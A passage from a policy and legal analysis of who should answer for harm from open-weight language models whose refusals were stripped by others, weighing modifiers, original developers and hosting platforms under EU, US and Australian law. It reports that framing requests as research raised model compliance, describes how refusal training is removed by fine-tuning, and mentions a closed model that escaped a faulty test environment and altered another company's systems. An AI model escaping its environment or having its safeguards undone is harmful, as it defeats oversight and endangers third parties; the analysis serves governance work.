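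The directive also needs national legislation before victims can use it. Every member state has to update its law by 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third had published draft bills. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private defendant. But the courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state.

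Hobbyists remain subject to each country's ordinary tort law, which usually requires proof of fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to require safeguards from each party in the model's supply chain that are reasonable given its control over the model. They cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google had to act once it knew its search box was suggesting defamatory phrases about people. By analogy, a hobbyist who shares a modified model might have to take it down after learning of the harm it does.

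### Separating the modifier's share from the developer's

If the original model would have helped C anyway, A can fairly object to paying for the whole injury. Hacker and Holweg propose to settle this by running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results.

- If only the modified model produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier is liable.
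- If the original model already produces it, the original developer is liable.
- If the modification made an existing problem worse, both may be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

Under this test, A would probably be liable for the bombing, since Sokhansanj found that the gap between modified and unmodified models was widest for harmful instructions. A might not be liable if the original model rarely refused requests.

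Hacker and Holweg would also like developers to deposit reference copies of their original models in a voluntary repository. If a developer did not deposit a copy, the law could presume that the fault was in the original until the developer showed otherwise, though this would need new legislation. Comparing a modified model with its original is easier when the weights are open, because the original is usually still available to download and the court only has to know which original was modified.

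### What B added and what B knew

B's case is different because B did not alter the model's refusals. If a court ran the comparison test on A's version and B's compressed copy, it would probably find that both answer harmful requests similarly and conclude that B had not made the model more dangerous in that sense.

B made the model much easier to use, since C's home computer could run B's file but not A's. The passer-by could therefore argue that the bombing would not have happened without B. B may even be more exposed than A on factual causation, unless C could easily have found someone else's compressed copy.

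B's better defence is ignorance. If A stated on the model's page that the refusals were gone, B knowingly spread the file, and the argument about breach is much the same as for A. But if A left the page blank, or if B runs a script that compresses every popular new model, B may not have known. A duty to test every file for missing refusals before compressing it would fall mostly on people who handle harmless models. It would be more reasonable to hold B liable only for copies that B kept online despite a clear label or a specific warning.

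B could also be liable under the EU directive in two other ways, again only if B acts commercially. The definition of a manufacturer that DataGuidance quotes includes anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their own name or trademark on it. A re-sharer who rebrands A's model would meet this definition, but one who credits A probably would not. A distributor can also become liable if no manufacturer or other responsible business in the EU can be found and the distributor does not identify one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A commercial re-sharer would therefore have good reason to record where each model came from.

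### Defendants who are anonymous, abroad or broke

The passer-by is unlikely to recover much from A if nobody knows who A is. Choi acknowledges that liability is hard to enforce because open-source contributions are often free, non-commercial, anonymous and spread over many people. A US court can order a platform to hand over an uploader's account details, but these may be only a throwaway email address. If A lives abroad, the passer-by may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

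Someone who removes a model's safeguards and shares it may also be unable to pay for the harm. A person with savings of $10,000 cannot pay more than that, whether the harm comes to $100,000 or $100 million, so the threat of a larger award doesn't deter them any further. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its doctors has a name, an address and assets. If courts drew the line between these two cases badly, the hospital would still have to worry about liability that the individual could ignore.

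The early American chatbot lawsuits that Ramakrishnan cites are against companies that can pay damages, such as OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, which run the models themselves. But a few accounts supply most of the downloads of stripped models, so even a handful of successful claims against modifiers could have a large effect, if the people behind those accounts can be found. Firms that sell access to stripped models are easier to find and sue, because they have to take payments and attract customers.

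Liability can also discourage the testing and disclosure that would make modified models safer. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that tests for dangers creates evidence that it knew about them, and this knowledge can lead to punitive damages, an extra sum that courts award for especially bad conduct. Modifiers would face the same incentive not to test. A careful modifier who published test results under a real name would be easier to sue than one who tested nothing and used a pseudonym. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating honest testing and disclosure as evidence of reasonable care, but they could not eliminate it.

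### Liability compared with regulation

Lawsuits come after the harm and often fail to reach the person responsible, so some researchers have asked whether governments should regulate modifiers directly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compares three options for the EU and UK.

One option is to impose duties on the people who modify models, such as testing the result for dangerous new capabilities and reporting incidents. This places responsibility on those who make the change. But there are many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, so a uniform rule could burden harmless work. Many of them also know too little about the original model to assess its risks. Williams and colleagues would limit these duties to modifiers who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

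Another option is to require the original developer to guard against later changes. There are fewer developers than modifiers to supervise, but developers cannot predict every modification, and they may respond by restricting useful ones. Under the mildest option, governments would create no new duties and would only clarify how tort law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance. That keeps regulation narrow, but Williams and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They recommend that governments issue guidance now, include protection against modification in any rules for original developers, and prepare targeted duties for modifiers in case these measures fall short.

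Hacker and Holweg propose a middle course called "federated compliance", in which developers and modifiers share the work of testing. Someone who made a minor change would only have to document the change and think through its likely consequences. Someone who made a substantial change, such as disabling refusals, would have to assess the risks before release but would have fewer duties than the provider of a new model. Small firms could use simplified procedures but would remain fully liable. Modifiers could also enter their models in a voluntary registry.

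This could work well for businesses that customise models and want their customers' trust, but an anonymous hobbyist has no reason to join the registry and little to fear from ignoring the assessment. The proposal would also leave gaps in compensation, since the directive excludes most financial losses and claimants under national tort law usually have to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg would revive the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed to make such claims easier but has since withdrawn.

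Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single liability rule will suit every use of AI and every kind of harm. Strict product liability is easiest to justify against firms that sell models with their safeguards removed, while a fault-based rule fits individuals who knowingly publish dangerous ones. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that it cannot govern the most capable models on its own, and calls for government or independent experts to check how developers handle the risks before anyone gets hurt.

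## The case for making the original developer responsible

Checking a model before it can hurt people has to happen before the weights are public, when the original developer is the only party in the chain. The developer has chosen what the model learns and decides whether to publish it. It can also predict that other people will remove the safeguards and re-upload the model, since they have done this with thousands of earlier models. On this view, the main duty belongs to whoever decides whether to release the model, and it remains even if someone else later removes the safeguards.

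The developer also sets the limit on what a model stripped of its safeguards can do. A modifier removes the refusals, but the model gained its knowledge when the developer trained it. There are also far fewer developers than modifiers, which makes developers easier to supervise, as Williams and colleagues noted.

The case for holding the original developer responsible depends on what precautions it could have taken while still publishing the weights. Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make someone responsible for it. Car makers know that some customers will speed, but nobody expects them to stop selling cars.

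### What the Tech Against Terrorism pilot found

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley's non-profit, published a pilot test of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers framed requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. To judge whether an answer added anything, they compared it with what a competent person could gather from web searches in a similar time.

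About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what such searches would find. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot, adds that presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

Two of the 27 models were stripped versions that outsiders had made and published. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

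Among the intact models, the results depended more on the developer than on whether the weights were open. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest. A developer that publishes weights can evidently train refusals as well as one that does not. But Falcon3's score applies only to the copy the institute released, and is little guide to how the model would behave after someone like A had changed it.

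The pilot was deliberately limited. The testers asked each question once, in English, and did not follow up or reword it after a refusal. They covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on their list (the press release gives 151). Hadley therefore calls the figures lower bounds. This is reasonable for intact models, since a persistent user would try again. The two stripped models' scores are less precise than they look. If the testers divided the responses evenly, each model gave about 90, so the difference between 89% and 100% is roughly ten answers. Measuring the effect of stripping would also require comparing each stripped model with its own original rather than with the average for all 27.

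### Testing whether the safeguards come off

Hadley wants every developer of a frontier open-weight model (one of the most capable of its time) to try to remove its safeguards before release and publish the results. Hadley thinks a competent team could find out within a few weeks whether the safeguards can be removed. If they can, and the model is highly capable, the right response may be a controlled release or no release. Tech Against Terrorism says it does not want a ban on open models.

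Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had published such a test, but OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, is at least a partial precedent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies it as the only frontier open-weight model known to its authors whose developer had reported trying to make it harmful through further training before release.

The test could measure how much effort it took to remove the safeguards and what the model could do afterwards. A simple pass or fail would not be much use, because anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so every model would fail. What the model can do afterwards matters more than the effort. If the model without safeguards writes violent fiction and otherwise repeats what is in textbooks, the developer can publish with little worry. If it can guide a novice through making a pathogen,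 the refusals were the only protection, and they will not last because further training can remove them.

Testing the stripped version also treats careful and careless developers alike. A developer that never trained its model to refuse has no safeguards to remove and could claim that a removal test does not apply, even though its model may be just as dangerous as one stripped of its safeguards.

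There is no agreed way to run these tests yet. Results change with the settings, and a safeguard that survives one kind of tampering can fail against another. A developer that makes only a weak attempt to remove its own model's safeguards will get a reassuring result, so an independent group would need to repeat the tests. The published report could give the cost and outcome but leave out the method.

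Developers also have a legal reason not to test how easily their safeguards can be removed. Ramakrishnan's warning that testing creates evidence of what a company knew applies here too. A developer that had published proof that removal was easy would have trouble claiming that A's conduct was a surprise. If the law required every developer to test, none could gain a legal advantage by staying ignorant.

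Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, includes testing before release whether people could later get round the safeguards. It also reports a suggestion that open models should meet a higher bar than closed ones, because developers can do so little once the weights are released.

### How well the other precautions work

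Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal dangerous information but leaves that information in the model. A developer can instead filter the training data, for example by removing documents on dangerous pathogens, so that the model never learns the material. Someone who later strips the refusals then gets access to less of this material, and would have to collect suitable documents and train the model on them to add what is missing.

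*Open Technical Problems* describes mixed results from filtering training data. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to hold up fairly well against tampering. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss.

Filtering helps much less with general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. No one has shown how to remove knowledge of attacking computer networks while keeping the closely related knowledge of defending them. Fraud is even harder to prevent this way, since a scam email requires little except good prose. Even where filtering works, a user can give the model a textbook that contains the missing information. In one experiment, a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions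 about them when the researchers supplied a source containing the answers.

Some developers try to train models so that their safeguards are harder to remove. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, even the best defences fail after several hundred steps of further training. Methods that last longer tend to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. *Open Technical Problems* points out that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps. For now, these methods can only delay an attacker.

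A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small group or as a service on its own servers, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Four days before the weights came out, the British and American government testing institutes reported that K3 trailed the best closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to write attacks.

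Whether or not Moonshot intended those eleven days as a safety measure, they show what staging requires. Staging gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still change course, but someone has to be willing to delay the release if outsiders find one. Staging offers no further protection after the release.

### Whom the state laws bind

California's SB 1047 came close to writing this view into law before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives", which could include copies modified by others, caused or materially enabled critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A modifier would have become the developer of a new model only by spending more than $10 million on further training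 and using a great deal of computing power. Removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer's duty of care would still have covered a copy stripped of them.

Open-source advocates disliked this. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), written while the bill was before the legislature, stresses that a model is different from an application built on it. For example, ChatGPT is an application, and GPT-4o was the model inside it. The distinction favours the open-weight developer, because other people decide which filters, tools and customers an application will have. It matters less when the danger comes from information in the model itself. Newsom's stated objection was different: a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

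The state laws that followed require less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Under the California and New York laws, the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

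A and B are far below these thresholds, and the Palo Alto start-up is probably below them too. A large developer that publishes weights is covered if its model is big enough, but it does not have to make the safeguards hard to remove.

The original developer in the hypothetical case would probably also fall outside SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 32 billion parameters would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, many times more than developers normally use. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he later signed, because models small enough to run on C's home computer are too small for the law to cover.

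### The bills in Congress and the voluntary review

Some federal proposals deal with open weights directly. One from 2025 would have barred developers from deploying an advanced model, including by open-source release, unless they joined a federal testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* put the penalty at no less than $1 million a day.

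The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, took a milder approach. Under the bill, publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that moved a model from a closed service to open release might therefore have to make a new public disclosure. The bill also defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy, and catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from deployment. These definitions would give a developer good reason to consider people like A.

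It would not have to consider C's bombing, because a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Modifiers are outside the main duties, which apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A's changes would not clearly count as a reportable incident either, because the bill lists "unauthorized" modification of weights, and a permissive licence authorises modification.

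Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the new version the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, with no binding safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models. An earlier Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws and placed a duty of care on AI firms, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under that duty, courts across the country might have had to decide whether the removal of a model's safeguards was foreseeable.

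Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability rule seems poorly suited to the bombing, because C carried it out and the stripped model answered as A intended.

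The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open weights or modified models, and neither does Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three proposals. This omission may not matter much for approval before release, since a regulator could refuse while the developer still held the only copy. It matters more for SAFE's emergency powers, which could take a closed model offline but could not recall downloaded weights.

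The federal government has been reviewing advanced models under a nominally voluntary programme, following an executive order in June 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August that the programme "apparently" excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. This exclusion is likely but unconfirmed. The government had still not published the framework in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed its coverage among the questions that outsiders could not settle.

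Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got out of a faulty test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing version 1.2 from the scrutiny that 1.1 would receive just because its weights would be public.

### What strict duties would cost, and what they would miss

A legislature could go further and forbid the release of any model with removable safeguards. Because nobody knows how to prevent removal, this would amount to a ban on open-weight models. The hospital could no longer run and build on new models on its own servers, and outside researchers could no longer examine them closely. Even Hadley considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field.

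The ban also would not reach models already published, including the one on C's computer. This objection will matter less over time, because today's stripped models will seem weak compared with those of a few years from now, and a duty on new releases would affect what the next person in C's position can download.

Foreign developers are a more lasting problem. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban would cut off legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people need a hosting platform or a cloud company to get or run a large model, and that US law can reach both. Forcing a dangerous model off these services would deter ordinary businesses and many casual users, but it would do less to stop a determined group, which needs only one copy. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities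 are the real enforcement problem and hopes for cooperation with China.

Others doubt there is any point in requiring safeguards that A will remove. But most people use the original model, and its refusals still work for them. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, for instance by training it further through the developer's own service. The comparison is weak because the developer can watch that service and cut off a customer.

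A duty that grew with the danger would avoid the worst of these drawbacks. Developers could freely publish a model if the version without safeguards added little to what people can already find, but they would have to hold back the few models that could help someone cause mass casualties. Buytaert's exception for such models is consistent with this approach. Regulators would still have to decide how much added danger is too much. The July text of the FRONTIER Act suggests how hard that is, because it requires judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can measure either well.

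Even a well-chosen threshold would not prevent everyday crimes. A small, old model can write a convincing scam email, and no rule aimed at catastrophic capabilities would have stopped its developer from releasing the model.

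## The case for making hosting platforms responsible

After publishing a model, the original developer cannot do anything about A's version or B's copy. The platform that stores both files can refuse them, add a warning, keep them out of search results or delete them. It can do this as easily for a small, old model that writes scam emails as for a new and powerful one. The platform also has a publicly known name and address, and money, which A and B may lack.

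eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, calls such hosts "gatekeepers" and compares them to app stores. The comparison is fair in that a few platforms stand between many uploaders and many downloaders. But a phone may accept apps only from its maker's store, whereas C can run B's file wherever it came from.

Models are also harder for a platform to moderate than photographs, which a moderator can judge by looking at them. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call AI systems one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, since they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. A's model might write a thriller for one person and help plan a bombing for another. The platform has to judge the model by what it could produce, what A says about it, or what users have already done with it.

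### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans unlawful content, all sexual material involving minors, and sexual content made without explicit consent, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and captured the policy in August 2026. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also lists content that transmits or generates malicious code as prohibited.

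None of these bans mentions removing a model's refusals. The ban on generating malicious code doesn't clearly cover A's model, because many intact models will also write such code if someone disguises the request, and Hugging Face can't be applying the ban to all of them. Thousands of models on the platform have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, so the company evidently does not treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

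Two other clauses could apply to A. One lets Hugging Face moderate further kinds of content as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria or procedure, so Hugging Face could use it against stripped models at any time or not at all. The other requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Its wording is almost identical to that of an Australian rule.

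A user who reports a model on Hugging Face chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. The company's help page *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion, whereas reports about comments go to the company's moderation team. A public discussion is a good way to deal with a broken file or a disputed licence, but not to report that a model gives unusually good instructions for a bomb, because the report advertises the model.

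Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and an uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to an outside dispute body. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* accepts that a host has some responsibility for harm it may amplify, and describes the milder options of flagging models and tagging some as "Not For All Audiences". Such a tag warns people who come across a model by accident, but C was looking for such a model.

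Hugging Face has not enforced its rules consistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly designed to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. These models plainly broke the policy, and the reporter found them easily. If Hugging Face misses models whose file names show a violation, it is unlikely to catch a general-purpose model whose uploader says little about it.

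eSafety's guide for the public, *Hugging Face*, explains that the platform has files scanned for malicious code. The scan protects people who download a model against attacks hidden in the file, but it does not test what the model will write.

### GitHub, Ollama and other hosts

GitHub, where programmers share code, has a more specific rule on AI. It bans projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using AI tools to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how the makers have configured and marketed it. A modifier could probably offer a stripped model for writing crime fiction, but not recommend the same model for making extremist propaganda.

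GitHub is more lenient towards security research that criminals could also use. It rarely restricts such material, does so temporarily where feasible, and lets the owners appeal. It recommends, but does not require, that they label anything potentially harmful in a disclaimer.

These rules matter because much of the software built on models with their safeguards removed is on GitHub. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications there that use, recommend or default to such a model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The 25% is a rough figure because the classification was done with an AI model and nobody checked it by hand.

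Ollama is a program for running models at home. Its online library lets users download a compressed model with a single command. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is available by default in Ollama's library. A host that makes a few stripped models very easy to use may therefore contribute more to the use of such models than a host that stores thousands.

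In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people after payment processors objected to its content. Payment companies can force a change faster than most legislatures can, but they aren't accountable to voters, and a host that doesn't charge its users can ignore them.

10a Labs' search did not cover private sites, direct downloads, or ModelScope, a Chinese platform run by Alibaba. The known number of stripped models is therefore a minimum, and uploaders can share a model elsewhere if one host rejects it.

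### Australia's rules for model platforms

Australia has gone further than most countries in giving hosts of AI models duties of their own. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect on 22 December 2024, defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that has making models available as one of its purposes and lets users upload them. The main duties of such a platform are as follows:

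- Under section 13(3)(a), its terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of someone using their model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Section 13(5) makes the platform enforce this when it learns of a breach.
- Under section 15(4), a platform that learns of such a use of a model must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model.
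- Under section 22(2), it must have systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for such material.
- Under sections 27 and 28, it must give users a way to complain, acknowledge complaints promptly, investigate them and report the outcome to the person who complained.

These rules apply to text as well as images. Pro-terror material includes instructions for a terrorist act, so the rules cover a language model that will explain how to carry out a bombing. A would struggle to show appropriate steps to minimise that risk after removing the main protection against it. The rules don't ban stripped models altogether, because A could comply by keeping the refusals on terrorism and child abuse and removing the rest.

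The rules are much weaker for other crimes. Sections 13(3)(a) and 15(4) do not cover a model that someone uses to commit fraud. Detailed instructions for other crimes can fall into a second category, "class 1B". Users can report this material under section 27, even when a model from the platform produced it elsewhere. The platform must investigate the report, but the specific duty to act against the model does not apply.

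The word "appropriate" leaves the platform some discretion. Under section 11, whether an action is appropriate depends partly on whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the service's scale and reach, so Hugging Face would have to do more than a small university archive.

Australia requires less of the original developer. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) places developers that supply models to other businesses in the lowest risk tier. The maximum penalty for a platform that breaks the standard is 30,000 penalty units for an individual and 150,000 for a corporation, or A$49.5 million at A$330 a unit. eSafety can also issue a formal warning, accept a binding undertaking or seek an injunction. It generally pursues systemic failures rather than single incidents.

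Hugging Face has already changed its terms in response to a warning from eSafety that Australians had downloaded models from the platform and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. In November 2025 the regulator announced that Hugging Face now required all account holders to minimise this risk in the models they upload. ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for Australian users, but the sentence it quotes doesn't limit the requirement to them.

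We lack evidence that the new terms reduced the supply of stripped language models. 10a Labs found that monthly uploads of stripped models and their copies to Hugging Face peaked at between 879 and 1,077 in early 2026, a few months after the terms changed. The total might have been even higher without the new terms, because a tool that automates the removal of safeguards appeared at about the same time. But uploads could hardly have continued openly on that scale if Hugging Face had applied the clause to every model advertised as never refusing requests.

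Hugging Face's reporting system may also need to change. Section 27(4) forbids platforms from revealing a complainant's identity to other users without consent. If the public discussion that follows a report shows who made the report, Hugging Face would need to also offer a private way to report.

### Whether GitHub is a model platform

In May 2025 eSafety wrote to GitHub that it considered the site a model distribution platform and doubted that it was complying. The regulator pointed to an image model that, according to research, people had used to create child sexual abuse material. eSafety wrote that the original might no longer be on GitHub, but that it understood the same model, or substantially the same one, was still available there.

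GitHub replied that distributing models was not one of its purposes. It blocks ordinary files above 100 MiB, and its service for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 GiB. Most models are bigger, so GitHub mainly hosts the code and documentation that go with them.

On 5 June eSafety rejected this argument. It said that making models available need only be "a" purpose of a service, and that GitHub offered a selection of models through its GitHub Models feature. Users could upload a large model in pieces, and it did not matter that the site was ill-suited to this. eSafety also argued that "models" included supporting code, scripts and documentation.

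GitHub answered that users could not upload anything to GitHub Models, which offered a small, curated selection with filters that nobody could turn off. It added that it does not run the models in users' projects and so could not detect their misuse. It suggested that the rules for social media services fitted it. The emails, which eSafety later released, do not show whether the disagreement was resolved.

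eSafety has the better argument about file sizes. B could split a 16-gigabyte model into pieces, and the standard asks only whether a platform allows uploads. Its use of GitHub Models is more doubtful, because that feature satisfies one half of the definition (making models available) while a different part of GitHub satisfies the other half (letting users upload them). GitHub could fairly object that the definition describes a place where people share their own models.

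Including code and documentation would let eSafety act against software for removing safeguards even when the weights are elsewhere, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary research code. GitHub's complaint that it cannot see misuse is weaker, at least against section 15(4), which applies only once a platform knows about the misuse. The complaint is stronger against section 22(2), which requires a platform to disrupt attempts at misuse without waiting for a report.

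### Models that the host runs

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", demonstrations that let visitors use a model in their browser. These run on machines the platform provides, so the company could check each request and response, as developers of closed models do.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) found in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, that few of these demonstrations contain such checks. On 25 June 2026, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 types of task, then had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained a check on the output, and none checked what the user had typed or uploaded. The review covered only code written by each Space's creator, so it would have missed any filter that Hugging Face ran separately.

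The researchers also asked nine leading image-editing models, without disguising the request, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces, logged the requests for a week and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the sexual requests, about 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or roughly 53 requests, targeted a minor.

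Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs as sexual, but the true figure could be lower. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing about who sent each request, so a few persistent users could account for many of them, especially if the error messages led people to reword their requests and retry. The 73% also covers only image editing, so it does not show how people use language models with their safeguards removed. Even so, 53 requests for sexual images of minors in one week, on a handful of new pages, are strong evidence that a platform should not run such tools unfiltered.

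The Australian standard normally requires a service that generates sexual or violent imagery to prevent abusive outputs and test its models regularly. A note to the definition excludes model distribution platforms from that category, even if visitors can generate such images on the site. These platforms must still disrupt abuse under section 22(2), but the detailed duties do not apply to them. This exemption is hard to justify if responsibility depends on control.

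### Notice and removal in the EU

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), a host can be liable for illegal content that a user has stored only if it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload. Hugging Face therefore does not have to test every model to see whether someone has removed its safeguards.

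Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report content electronically. The person reporting must explain why the content is illegal and say exactly where it is. If a careful host could recognise the illegality from the report without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about it. It must then act or risk losing its protection, although its liability depends on other laws.

The passer-by injured in C's bombing could report A's model, but the report might achieve nothing because the Act's removal duty covers only content that breaks EU or national law. No general EU rule makes it illegal to publish a language model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The duty matters more when another law forbids a particular kind of system, as the EU's new ban on AI for making sexual abuse imagery does. Hugging Face may also remove a lawful model that breaks the platform's policy, but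 it must then give A reasons and a way to challenge the decision.

Even a successful report about A's page would not cover B's. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about a defamatory post, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies and, within limits, equivalent ones. A host can easily find exact copies of A's file by comparing digital fingerprints. B's compressed version has a different fingerprint, so the host would have to rely on B's description or more elaborate detection methods to find it.

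Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security, even where the content is legal. This duty could cover models with their safeguards removed, but Hugging Face may have too few users for it to apply. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reports more than 18 million users worldwide, though the EU's count would also include visitors without an account.

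### Protection for hosts in the United States

US law gives hosts much stronger protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even after a victim has told the service about harmful content. If the passer-by sued the platform for failing to delete A's model, the platform would ask the court to dismiss the claim under Section 230, even if it knew what the model could do.

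Section 230's protection has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property. Congress could therefore make it a crime for hosts to knowingly distribute certain models. State legislatures have less freedom because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so a state law modelled on the Australian standard would face an immediate legal challenge.

Courts have not settled whether model weights are "information" under Section 230. They might instead see a model as a product, and a claim that the product is dangerous would not treat the host as a publisher. Section 230 also does not protect a service from claims over content it helped to create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied a housing site this protection for discriminatory questions it required users to answer. Hugging Face would therefore have a weaker defence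 for an image made in a Space on its own servers than for a file that C downloaded.

Section 230 protects users as well as platforms, which could help B. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court protected a woman who had reposted someone else's defamatory article. B could argue that someone who re-shares A's model is in the same position. The passer-by would reply that B changed the file by compressing it, but compression did not remove the refusals. If courts agreed with B, Section 230 could defeat a negligence claim against B before a jury considered what B knew. A could not easily use the same defence, because A made the change that the lawsuit is about.

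The law also protects a platform that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Hugging Face could delete every model with its safeguards removed and face little risk of being sued by the uploaders. American law thus mostly leaves hosts to decide whether to act as gatekeepers.

### Whether removal works

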